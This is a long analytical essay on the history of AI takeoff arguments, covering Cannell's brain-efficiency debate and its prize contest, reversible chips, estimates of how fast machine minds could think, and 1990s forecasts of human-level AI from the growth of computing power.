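Forethought's software estimate treats the brain as a level that machines can surpass, but in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a long post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain's efficiency suggests hardware is running out of room to improve. If the brain is six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than a practical computer could be, he reasoned, then chips that match it could still improve by about six orders of magnitude. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and an intelligence explosion could make it happen in much less time. But if the brain is already near the limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve, and the takeoff will be slower.

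According to Cannell, Yudkowsky said in late 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the physical limit. Cannell estimated that it was within about one order of magnitude.

Cannell's argument starts with reliability. At the Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, thermal noise flips a bit nearly half the time. He calculated that getting the error rate down to one in a hundred takes about 0.1 electronvolts. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work, would need about 1 electronvolt per bit, roughly fifty times the Landauer limit, to make only a couple of errors a month.

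The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a computer needs the extra energy to hold a bit steady, but can in principle recover nearly all of it when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whose paper Cannell had cited, says the same. Cannell replied that every conventional computer does waste the whole amount. Both statements are correct, and much of the dispute followed the same pattern.

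They disagreed in a similar way about synapses, the junctions between neurons. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. Cannell calculated that doing this in analogue form at 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles, which DaemonicSigil converted to about 6,000 electronvolts. But no physical law requires the multiplication to be analogue, and DaemonicSigil put the minimum for a digital one at less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell objected that this ignored the design of any real multiplier and its wiring. He had a point, because the low figure depends on the circuit erasing almost nothing along the way, as does Forethought's figure of ten bits.

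Cannell's model of wiring held up less well. He treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which gives off heat when it copies a bit to the next. This gives about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre, or perhaps 10 with low voltages and elaborate error correction. Real chips use about as much, which Cannell took as strong support for the model. He used it to estimate that the brain's wiring would need about one watt out of a total of ten, or a tenth of a watt with less reliable signals.

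In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each hold a bit. If someone takes a tenth of a nanosecond to raise the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. No part of the wire holds an old bit that the next one has to overwrite, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply at each step along the wire.

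Byrnes instead attributed the heat to chips using the same voltage for switching transistors and sending signals along wires. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire would be easy to distinguish from noise at less than one. Since the energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, a voltage nearly a thousand times too high wastes almost a million times too much energy. Engineers could in principle avoid this with tiny voltage converters at each transistor, or with a different kind of switch, and some of these devices have worked in laboratories. Byrnes wrote that he wasn't "particularly holding [his] breath" for a commercial version. His explanation predicts about the same losses for present chips as Cannell's does, so the match that had impressed Cannell isn't evidence for one over the other.

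A contestant in the prize competition that followed tested the tile model on a commercially available coaxial cable. A hundred metres of it, carrying one watt at 5 gigahertz, loses 906 milliwatts as heat and can deliver 160 billion bits per second. That comes to about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the lowest figure Cannell thought possible. Coaxial cable is far too thick to wire a processor, but it is still an ordinary metal wire, which the tile model was supposed to cover.

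Outside experts also doubted that the brain is close to the thermodynamic limit. In *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), notes compiled by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Frank describes most signalling in biology as highly wasteful and sees no sign that evolution moved towards anything like reversible computing. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the long fibre that carries its signals, and he expects this process to be very far from the theoretical limits. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* supports Cannell on one narrow point, reporting that axons may already be about as small as physics allows.

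Cannell's own figures for the brain imply roughly as much headroom as Yudkowsky had claimed, if measured against Forethought's ceiling. Cannell gave the brain about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each working on average once every two seconds. That is 10^14 operations per second on ten watts, or 10^13 per joule, which matches Forethought's figure for chips in 2025 and is 6.5 orders of magnitude below its ceiling. (Bostrom's higher figure of 10^17 operations per second would leave about 3.5.) Cannell, however, measured against the best conventional machine that engineers could expect to build. He put the GPUs of 2021 one or two orders of magnitude from that limit, which is close to Epoch's estimate.

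### How the contest ended

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's post but couldn't judge the physics, so in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) he offered money to people who would check it. Entries could win by moving the debate forward, whether or not they were right. One commenter asked how the brain could be near the physical limit when each signal across a synapse takes some 10,000 molecules, which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores its strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, so it needs much more precision than a single bit. The commenter thought this still didn't explain why it takes 10,000 molecules.

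The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments. In July 2023, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a user called spxtr as the four winners. Each received $150, and Cannell paid part of the prize money himself. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas but was now much more sceptical. He thought the tile model was "likely invalid", though he still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible. He called his own assessment a layman's, so the award didn't settle the physics, but the arguments about the wires are good evidence by themselves.

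Cannell had often written that the brain was near the thermodynamic limits on computation, but he also conceded that he should have said "conventional computation." The omission mattered because readers will assume that no future inventor, human or machine, could get past "thermodynamic limits."

### Reversible chips

Cannell defended his narrower claim by saying that hardly anybody was working on reversible computers. Frank's 2020 estimate supports him: the world had spent tens of millions of dollars on them over several decades, compared with trillions on ordinary computing. Frank also thought the transition to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers had solved the basic problems. He has since joined Vaire Computing, a London company that Hannah Earley and Rodolfo Rosini started in 2021 to build reversible chips.

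Bennett had shown that a chemical computer uses more energy per step the faster it runs. Earley (2022) proved in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* that this holds for any reversible computer in contact with warm surroundings. Thermal noise keeps pushing the machine into wrong states, and correcting them produces heat. The minimum heat per operation is proportional to the speed, so two processors at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed while producing half the heat.

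In an earlier paper, *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), Earley worked out what this implies for large machines. A conventional computer made 100 times wider can shed only 10,000 times as much heat through its surface, so it can do only 10,000 times as much work. A reversible computer could do 100,000 times as much, but each part would run at a tenth of the speed. Sandberg's reversible sphere, which grew a thousandfold in radius and slowed to 3% of its original speed, follows the same rule.

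This suits AI better than most kinds of computing. As Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* explains, AI programs already split their work among many processors, so a data centre could save energy by using more chips and running each one more slowly, though it would have to buy more hardware.

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, uses adiabatic logic. An ordinary chip changes a bit by connecting it abruptly to the power supply, and the energy ends up as heat. Ice River raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so some of the energy returns to a circuit on the chip and powers the next step. Vaire said in May 2025 that its components could halve the electricity that many computations use, though Kahn (2025) noted in *Fortune* that nobody had independently verified this. When Vaire tested the chip that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same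 computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adding circuit (which would be a saving of 29%) and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors.

Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would aim to compete with ordinary chips on power, performance and area. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and that in theory reversible chips might be up to 4,000 times as efficient as irreversible ones. On its website, Vaire states its "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years". But in April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early chips as proofs of concept.

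A 30% saving is about 0.15 of an order of magnitude. Even a 4,000-fold improvement, if measured from present chips, would leave them nearly three orders of magnitude short of Forethought's ceiling. For now, reversible techniques might bring chips closer to the Landauer limit, but going past it is a much more distant prospect.

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counted about a dozen programmes that had made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as their designers expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. He compared the repeated funding of similar projects to an "infinite loop" and blamed the failures on the inductors, the components that store energy between one step and the next. A reversible chip takes in nearly as much power as an ordinary one and saves energy by returning most of it. Its inductors must absorb and release that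 power on every cycle, and ordinary inductors lose too much.

DeBenedictis proposed superconducting inductors, which work only when very cold. Chips that control quantum computers already run at about four degrees above absolute zero, and he calculated that one layer of inductors would be enough for a small one. NVIDIA's B200, a leading AI chip, would need hundreds of layers. Even so, he told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

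The circuits also have to be almost entirely reversible. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a software tool for designing such circuits, notes that an adiabatic gate that erases a bit loses the full energy of its stored charge, far more than kT ln 2. Each irreversible step left in the circuit therefore loses nearly as much energy as it would in an ordinary circuit, and eliminating those steps requires extra wires and extra reversible steps.

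### Would an efficient brain rule out a fast takeoff?

Several of Cannell's critics thought it would make little difference if he was right that conventional hardware can't do much better than the brain, because the hard takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind begins with software. In that scenario, an AI rewrites its own code and becomes far more capable on computers it already has or can rent. The new code wouldn't change how much heat a transistor gives off, but it could use a method that needs fewer operations, and the efficiency of the brain's cells doesn't limit that reduction.

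Cannell replied that the gains had to come from somewhere. Yudkowsky had cited the brain's wasteful hardware to support his view, and expected nanotechnology to supply better hardware later in the process. Cannell also argued that the brain's software is hard to beat, since evolution had worked on its wiring and ways of learning for as long as on its cells. He saw no sign that artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain, learned more than it does from the same data. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, while an older person has taken in perhaps 10 billion. Cannell estimated that a similar model would need a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as a person to match human performance.

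He described this side of his case as "softer and less quantitative", and it is much weaker than the hardware side. Existing programs learn less efficiently than people, but that doesn't rule out a program that learns more efficiently than people do. Another critic pointed out that a rat's brain would probably look just as efficient by Cannell's physical measures, yet human brains, made of the same kinds of cells, can do much that a rat's can't. Forethought used the same gap between machines and people as evidence that machines have room to improve. On both readings, machines could improve by several orders of magnitude before they learn as efficiently as people do, and the disagreement is about how much further they could go.

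Even Cannell's own conclusions leave room for a sudden jump. He wrote in 2022 that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model in about a month for about a million dollars, and run a thousand copies of it on about a thousand GPUs. They lacked the knowledge to do this, but the chips were already on sale.

An AI doesn't have to be as energy-efficient as a brain. One participant in the prize discussion calculated that a machine with human abilities could use a thousand times as much power as a brain, and its electricity would still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker. Cannell largely agreed, though he thought efficiency would matter a lot for robots, and said the supply of GPUs was a far tighter limit than energy. He also thought that with brain-like efficiency, the world's power supply could eventually support up to a trillion artificial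 minds. He expected progress to be "mostly smooth continuous (but crazy transformative)", with a singularity in about 2048.

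## Would a machine mind think a million times faster than a person?

Cannell and his critics argued mostly about energy, but many writers on AI risk compare the speeds of brains and chips instead. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while transistors can switch on and off billions of times per second. A mind that ran on transistors might therefore think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, and a takeoff could be over before people had time to organize a response.

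The claim is about serial speed, which is easy to confuse with the total amount of computing. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, Moravec complained that computers were 100,000 to a million times "too slow" to match the nervous system at the jobs it specializes in, such as vision. Processors already ran at millions of cycles per second, so each part was thousands of times faster than a neuron, but computers had far too few parts.

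### Where the million came from

In "Thinking Machines", the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated that a brainlike electronic device would work about a million times faster than a brain. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and he put the experimental electronic switches of the 1980s at a hundred million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at less than 100 metres per second, and through electronics about a million times faster. Drexler used the smaller ratio because he expected signal speed to limit the machine. He called the comparison crude, and noted that a synapse is more complicated than a switch because it changes as the brain learns.

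Some Extropians used the chapter as a reference. In late 1998, a list member doubted that anyone could shrink something as intricate as a brain. Another member, Jenkins, answered, "I cannot improve on the case made by Drexler on this". He linked to the chapter and told the doubter to scroll about three quarters of the way down, roughly where the speed estimate is.

Yudkowsky's *Nanotechnology* (1996) mentions the idea only in passing, in a message to someone *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. He lists ways to redesign the mind, such as abolishing pain and remembering more than seven items at once, and adds, without giving a calculation, that there is no reason "why we shouldn't think millions of times faster".

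Yudkowsky argued that a millionfold speedup was physically possible in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He mentioned the speeds of neurons and nerve signals, but he argued mainly from heat. He said that each operation at a synapse gives off more than a million times the heat set by the Landauer limit, so it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without making it smaller or colder, and without reversible computing. A subjective year would then pass every 31 seconds, and a millennium in about eight and a half hours. He repeated the argument that year in a blog post, *True Sources of Disagreement*, where a commenter replied that he should have specified irreversible operations, since reversible ones can give off almost no heat.

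The Landauer limit is about energy, so it doesn't imply that a machine would complete each step in a millionth of the time a brain takes. It still matters for speed, because a fast machine has to be small, which makes it harder to cool. A signal moving at 100 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. In a machine a million times faster, a signal would have to cross in 1.5 nanoseconds, in which light travels 45 centimetres. If the machine used as much energy per operation as a brain does, it would need about 20 megawatts, and a sphere 45 centimetres wide would have to shed about half as much heat per square metre as the surface of the Sun. Yudkowsky therefore had a reason to care about efficiency, although signals in most nerve fibres move much more slowly than 100 metres per second, so the machine could be wider and easier to cool.

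In *Superintelligence*, excerpted by AI Impacts as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom wrote that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary, puts this second ratio at about two million. Bostrom also calculated how large a mind could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within ten milliseconds. A biological brain could fill about a tenth of a cubic metre, and an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet.

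Bostrom's best-known illustration uses a smaller speed-up. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage, in which a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon and watches a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours. (A cup falls from a table in about 0.4 seconds, so just over an hour would be closer.)

The estimated speed-up stayed at around a million times while the argument for it changed. Drexler based it on signal speed and Yudkowsky on heat, and there is no physical reason for those two ratios to match. Neither they nor Bostrom worked out how many steps a machine would need for one thought, and the speed-up depends on that number at least as much as on switching speed.

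### A thousand steps per spike

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the organization that grew out of the Singularity Institute, allowed for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They assumed that a transistor switches a billion times per second or more, that the fastest neurons fire 100 times per second, and that the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. The speed-up is then

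10^9 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains the figure of 1,000. A crude brain model that treats each neuron as either firing or not firing could run at the full speed of its transistors, but it would probably leave out too much to think. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore imagined that hundreds of transistors represent the strength of each spike and have to change state 1,000 times in sequence as the spike travels. They considered this a very generous allowance. They said there was no consensus on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "deciding" whether to fire, but they would be surprised if it required much more than 1,000 sequential steps.

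They meant this as a lower bound on what is physically possible, and said explicitly that it wasn't a prediction about what it would take to simulate a real neuron. The supplement adds that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, "if not millions or billions".

The calculation depends on how many steps have to wait for earlier ones, not on the number of transistors per neuron, because transistors that work side by side add no delay. An ordinary processor takes roughly eight clock cycles to multiply two numbers, so 1,000 cycles allow more than a hundred multiplications in a row. That seems generous for arithmetic, but AI chips spend a lot of their time on other things.

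### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, one of the winners of the contest over Cannell's post, made this point in 2024 in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, but one tick is too short to do anything useful. On NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, fetching data from the nearest shared memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With the other delays included, any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

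A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must finish each one before starting the next. Erdil considered a typical model with about 100 layers and at least two matrix multiplications per layer, each of which needs the result of the previous one. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token. The model can therefore write only about 50 tokens per second in sequence, although it can serve many users at once.

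Erdil's figures can be used in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula if one matrix multiplication counts as one round of spikes. At the A100's top clock speed of 1.41 billion ticks per second, a multiplication that lasts 100 microseconds takes 141,000 ticks, compared with the 1,000 that they allowed. This reduces the speed-up from 10,000 times to 100 times. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the speed-up would be about 2,000 times, but most of the chip would be idle.

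Erdil went further and wrote that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. He estimated that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as NVIDIA's H100, and that a model uses 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. A machine with the brain's computing power could then produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, so by this measure the model in his example was 20 to 200 times slower than a brain. He suggested comparing minds by total computing power instead of clock speed.

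I don't think the latency figures support a conclusion this strong, because the total amount of computing doesn't determine how long a chain of dependent steps will take.

A person talks at about 2.5 words, or 3.3 tokens, per second, so a model that writes 50 tokens per second is about 15 times faster. The same model is 100 times faster than a person if the measure is rounds of computation, and up to 200 times slower if it is arithmetic. None of these measures is obviously the speed of thought. People don't put every thought into words, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a question that a person answers at a glance.

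### Faster chips

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second came from requiring each chip to do close to its maximum amount of work, which keeps costs down. It is not a physical limit, and some systems already run much faster. In November 2024 Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate that store the model's data next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, reported 969 tokens per second on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest open models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that ran on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second. The same month, the start-up Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens per second from a chip with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently wired into it. That is about 5,000 times faster than speech, but the model is far less capable than a person.

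The table shows what larger speed-ups would require of a model with 200 steps per token, if talking is the measure.

| Speed-up | Tokens per second | Time for each step | Time for a year of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 330 | 15 microseconds | 3.7 days |
| 10,000 | 33,000 | 150 nanoseconds | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 1.5 nanoseconds | 31 seconds |

At 10,000 times human speed, each matrix multiplication would have to finish in about 200 A100 clock cycles, which looks hard but possible on a chip designed for the purpose. At a million times, it would have to finish in two cycles, including the time to move the result to the next layer. A model with fewer layers would have more time for each step, but Erdil noted that removing layers also makes the output worse.

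An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil with a design for a machine that could think a million times faster than a person. It would give each of a model's connections its own multiplier instead of reusing the same circuits for every layer. GPT-3 has 175 billion connections, and an H100 has the equivalent of about 564,000 multipliers, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. He calculated that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain, if a brain works at one or two thousand steps per second.

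Erdil answered that the speed of light would be an obstacle to a machine this fast. A single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal could cross a kilometre of it only 300,000 times per second. That is 300 times the brain's thousand steps per second, far short of a million times. The engineer proposed using some 10,000 separate chips with optical links and putting each layer on its own cluster, so that most signals travelled only a short way. That helps, but the signal for each token still has to pass through every layer before the next token can start. Erdil thought the design might work but was not obviously feasible.

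Companies could get enough silicon for the machine, since they have already built data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The engineer nevertheless expected nobody to build it, because the owner could earn much more by sharing the same silicon among many slower models. Running a single train of thought would also leave most of the silicon idle, because only one of the 100 layers would be working on a token at any moment.

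### Possible, or likely at takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares only claimed that physics permits very fast minds, and Erdil's measurements of the A100 don't refute that. But an argument for a fast takeoff requires the speed to be available when the takeoff begins. If an AI first has to design new chips and wait for somebody to manufacture them, the speed it gains from those chips can't explain how it reached that point in a week.

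AI has often been slow at a task when it first became able to do it. One of Erdil's critics claimed that whenever AI could do a task at all, it did the task far faster than people. Erdil gave chess as a counterexample. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, at normal speed that year, but it needed a supercomputer. Erdil also pointed out that computers are at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people at multiplying numbers but only a little over one order of magnitude faster at writing text, so their speed at one task is a poor guide to their speed at another.

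In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had largely accepted the point about timing. He couldn't rule out that the first advanced AI would think more slowly than a person while already using a large share of the world's computing power, which would make it hard to speed up. He noted that the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004, and no longer expected faster hardware to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. He still expected "some sort of incredibly fast thinking" eventually, because processors were already so much faster than neurons, but wrote that the stage at which it would come "is hard to guess".

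He expected the speed to come from software instead. The first AI designs would probably take far more sequential steps than they needed, and better algorithms could remove many of them, perhaps all at once. This is a better argument for speed early in a takeoff, because better algorithms can run on existing chips. But the speedup is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how wasteful the first design is.

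A fast takeoff doesn't need a million-fold speed-up. At 100 times human speed, a decade of thought takes about five weeks. If thinking speed were the only limit on research, that would be enough for a takeoff within months, and it would hardly matter whether the speed-up was 10,000-fold or a million-fold. But in many fields researchers also have to wait for experiments, and the faster they think, the larger the share of their time they spend waiting.

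### One fast mind or many copies

A company with a trained model can run thousands of copies of it without any new kind of chip. Bostrom listed copying as a separate advantage of digital minds, along with sharing memories and having the same goals. But copies speed up only work that can be divided among them. Under Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science, if a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, even unlimited copies need at least a tenth of the time one copy would take. A mind that thinks 100 times faster does all the thinking in a hundredth of the time, including the sequential part.

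Yudkowsky argued in the 2013 paper that much of science has to happen in sequence. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and Intel didn't hire twice as many researchers to get new chips twice as fast. He thought an extra decade did much more for science than extra scientists did. His favourite example was a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

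The game is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum, so he knew what his opponents were thinking. Most of them were also much worse at chess than he was, and they could combine their ideas only by talking. Copies of an AI would all start with the skill of the best player, and might be able to pass what they learned directly to each other. Yudkowsky made this point himself, and it suggests that many copies could do much better than the same number of people, even if each copy thought no faster than a person.

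## Did the growth of computing power tell anyone when machine intelligence would come?

In the 1990s, several people on and around the Extropians list thought they could use the growth of computing power to predict roughly when someone would build a human-level AI. They estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, worked out how fast computers were improving, and extended the trend until computers matched the brain.

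The trend in computing power was known as Moore's law, though people used the name for different things. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. Forecasters usually applied the name to the amount of computing a dollar could buy, which they assumed doubled every 12 to 24 months.

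Even large errors in estimating the brain's computing power change the method's predicted date relatively little. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years, and a thousandfold error by fifteen. But the method also assumes that AI will arrive when the hardware does, and a more careful brain estimate can't make up for an error in that assumption.

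### From the retina to the brain

Moravec had spent years writing vision programs for robots, so he started with the retina, which does similar work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects edges or movement in a million small patches of an image about ten times per second. A good program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second. He expected home computers to reach this level before 2030.

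Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he counted the result as support for his estimate. But he gave no separate reason for that efficiency. An estimate ten times higher would have fitted the result just as well if he had assumed an efficiency of one three-hundredth.

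Moravec had already twice revised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10^12. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His predicted dates also changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but the date hardly changed because computers had improved faster than he had expected. Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 Moravec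 thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

In a commentary on Moravec's paper, Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good guide, because it is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He made his own estimate from cortical columns, which are clusters of about 100 neurons. He assumed a hundred million columns, each linked to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, the brain needs 10^16 operations per second. Moravec replied that counting signals was not very useful, because the result of the computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it".

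### Four people, one trend line

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the lower bound for the human brain's computing power. For the upper bound, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Assuming that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008, and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

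Bostrom was more careful about the trend than most. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, so his dates for the upper bound would be much less secure than those for the lower bound. He separately estimated how long neuroscientists would need to learn enough about the brain to imitate it, and called his answer of fifteen years "a wild guess". In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

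The earliest of these forecasts from the list itself is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 28 November 1996 to the man *Fortune* had interviewed. He wrote that the brain needs 10^17 operations per second and that computers could do 10^12, and he assumed that their speed would double every 18 months. At that rate, becoming 100,000 times faster takes 16.6 doublings, or 24.9 years, which would be late 2021. He added three years for machines to speed up their own development without limit, and put the singularity in about 2025.

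In the same message, Yudkowsky called his own arguments "totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic, because bacteria that double quickly at first still don't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. He still told the man that human history would end in less than thirty years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the idea of a singularity, estimated the human brain's computing power at 10^16 operations per second and compared computers by how much computing power $1,000 could buy.

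| Forecast | Operations per second | Hardware | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 10^17 | Current computers | Late 2021 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Home computer | Before 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 of computing | About 2023 |

The agreement between Yudkowsky's and Moravec's dates is less impressive than it looks, because two differences in their assumptions largely cancel. Yudkowsky's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain was a thousand times Moravec's, but Moravec's date was for a far cheaper machine.

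### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil also tried to explain why computing power should grow exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he let V stand for computing power per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that each depends on the other:

V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and in the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W, whose solution is W = W0e^(c1c2t), so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

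The first equation is the weak point because it assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and Kurzweil offered no measure of knowledge that would show this. He called the assumption conservative because innovations multiply one another. For example, a circuit and an algorithm that each double a computer's speed will together quadruple it. But if every innovation multiplies computing power, a different equation applies, and Kurzweil showed in an appendix that knowledge would then become infinite on a definite date. He rejected that result because matter and energy appear to be finite and the historical data didn't fit it.

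The assumption could also be too optimistic. If later discoveries add less computing power than earlier ones, so that it grows only with the square root of knowledge, then by the same reasoning computing power increases linearly over time. Simple exponential growth requires exact proportionality. Kurzweil knew from the data roughly what curve he needed, and his equations produce it, but they give no independent reason to expect it to continue.

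His data showed computing power growing faster than exponentially. It had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two in the middle, and every year by 2005. To reproduce this, he multiplied the second equation by the resources people devote to computing, which he assumed also grow exponentially. The equations also leave out experiments, factories and the physics of chips, and chip physics was about to change the trend.

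### Leitl's objection

Ten days before writing to *Fortune*'s interviewee, Yudkowsky had told the list that computer power doubles every two years. Another list member, Eugene Leitl (1996), answered that this was "not true" and that "we're in the saturation zone already." Leitl said that the speed at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising, and that chip designers were hiding this with tricks that made computers unpredictable. He expected one more jump when parallel machines became common, then a limit on how finely manufacturers could print circuits, and then a wait for nanotechnology. He also complained that his old home computer had started in about a second, while his new one needed a lot of software before he could begin to solve a problem.

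Moravec described how engineers had already warned in many mid-1970s articles that chips could not get much smaller, just before progress sped up. Research laboratories already had solutions, and manufacturers adopted them once they needed to.

Leitl looked wrong for eight years, as ordinary processors went from about 200 million cycles per second in 1996 to 3.8 billion by the end of 2004. Much of this increase came from applying a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues had described in 1974. If a designer halves a transistor's length, width and voltage, it can switch twice as fast while using a quarter of the power. Four such transistors fit in the space of the old one and together use the same power, so each generation of chips was denser and faster without running hotter.

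Dennard scaling broke down in about 2005. Transistors leak current when their voltage is too low, so designers could no longer reduce the voltage in step with the size, and faster clocks meant hotter chips. The fastest desktop processors today run at around 6 billion cycles per second, so clock speeds have less than doubled in more than two decades. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors and used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. GPUs took this furthest, with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel.

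Leitl predicted saturation too early, but he was right that parallel machines would provide the next jump. He was also right about memory, which still slowed the A100 in Erdil's measurements. The forecasts held up because the work of a brain divides well among many processors. Bostrom made this point in 1998, and in 2000 he suggested measuring Moore's law by how much computing a fixed sum of money buys.

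### The hardware came on time

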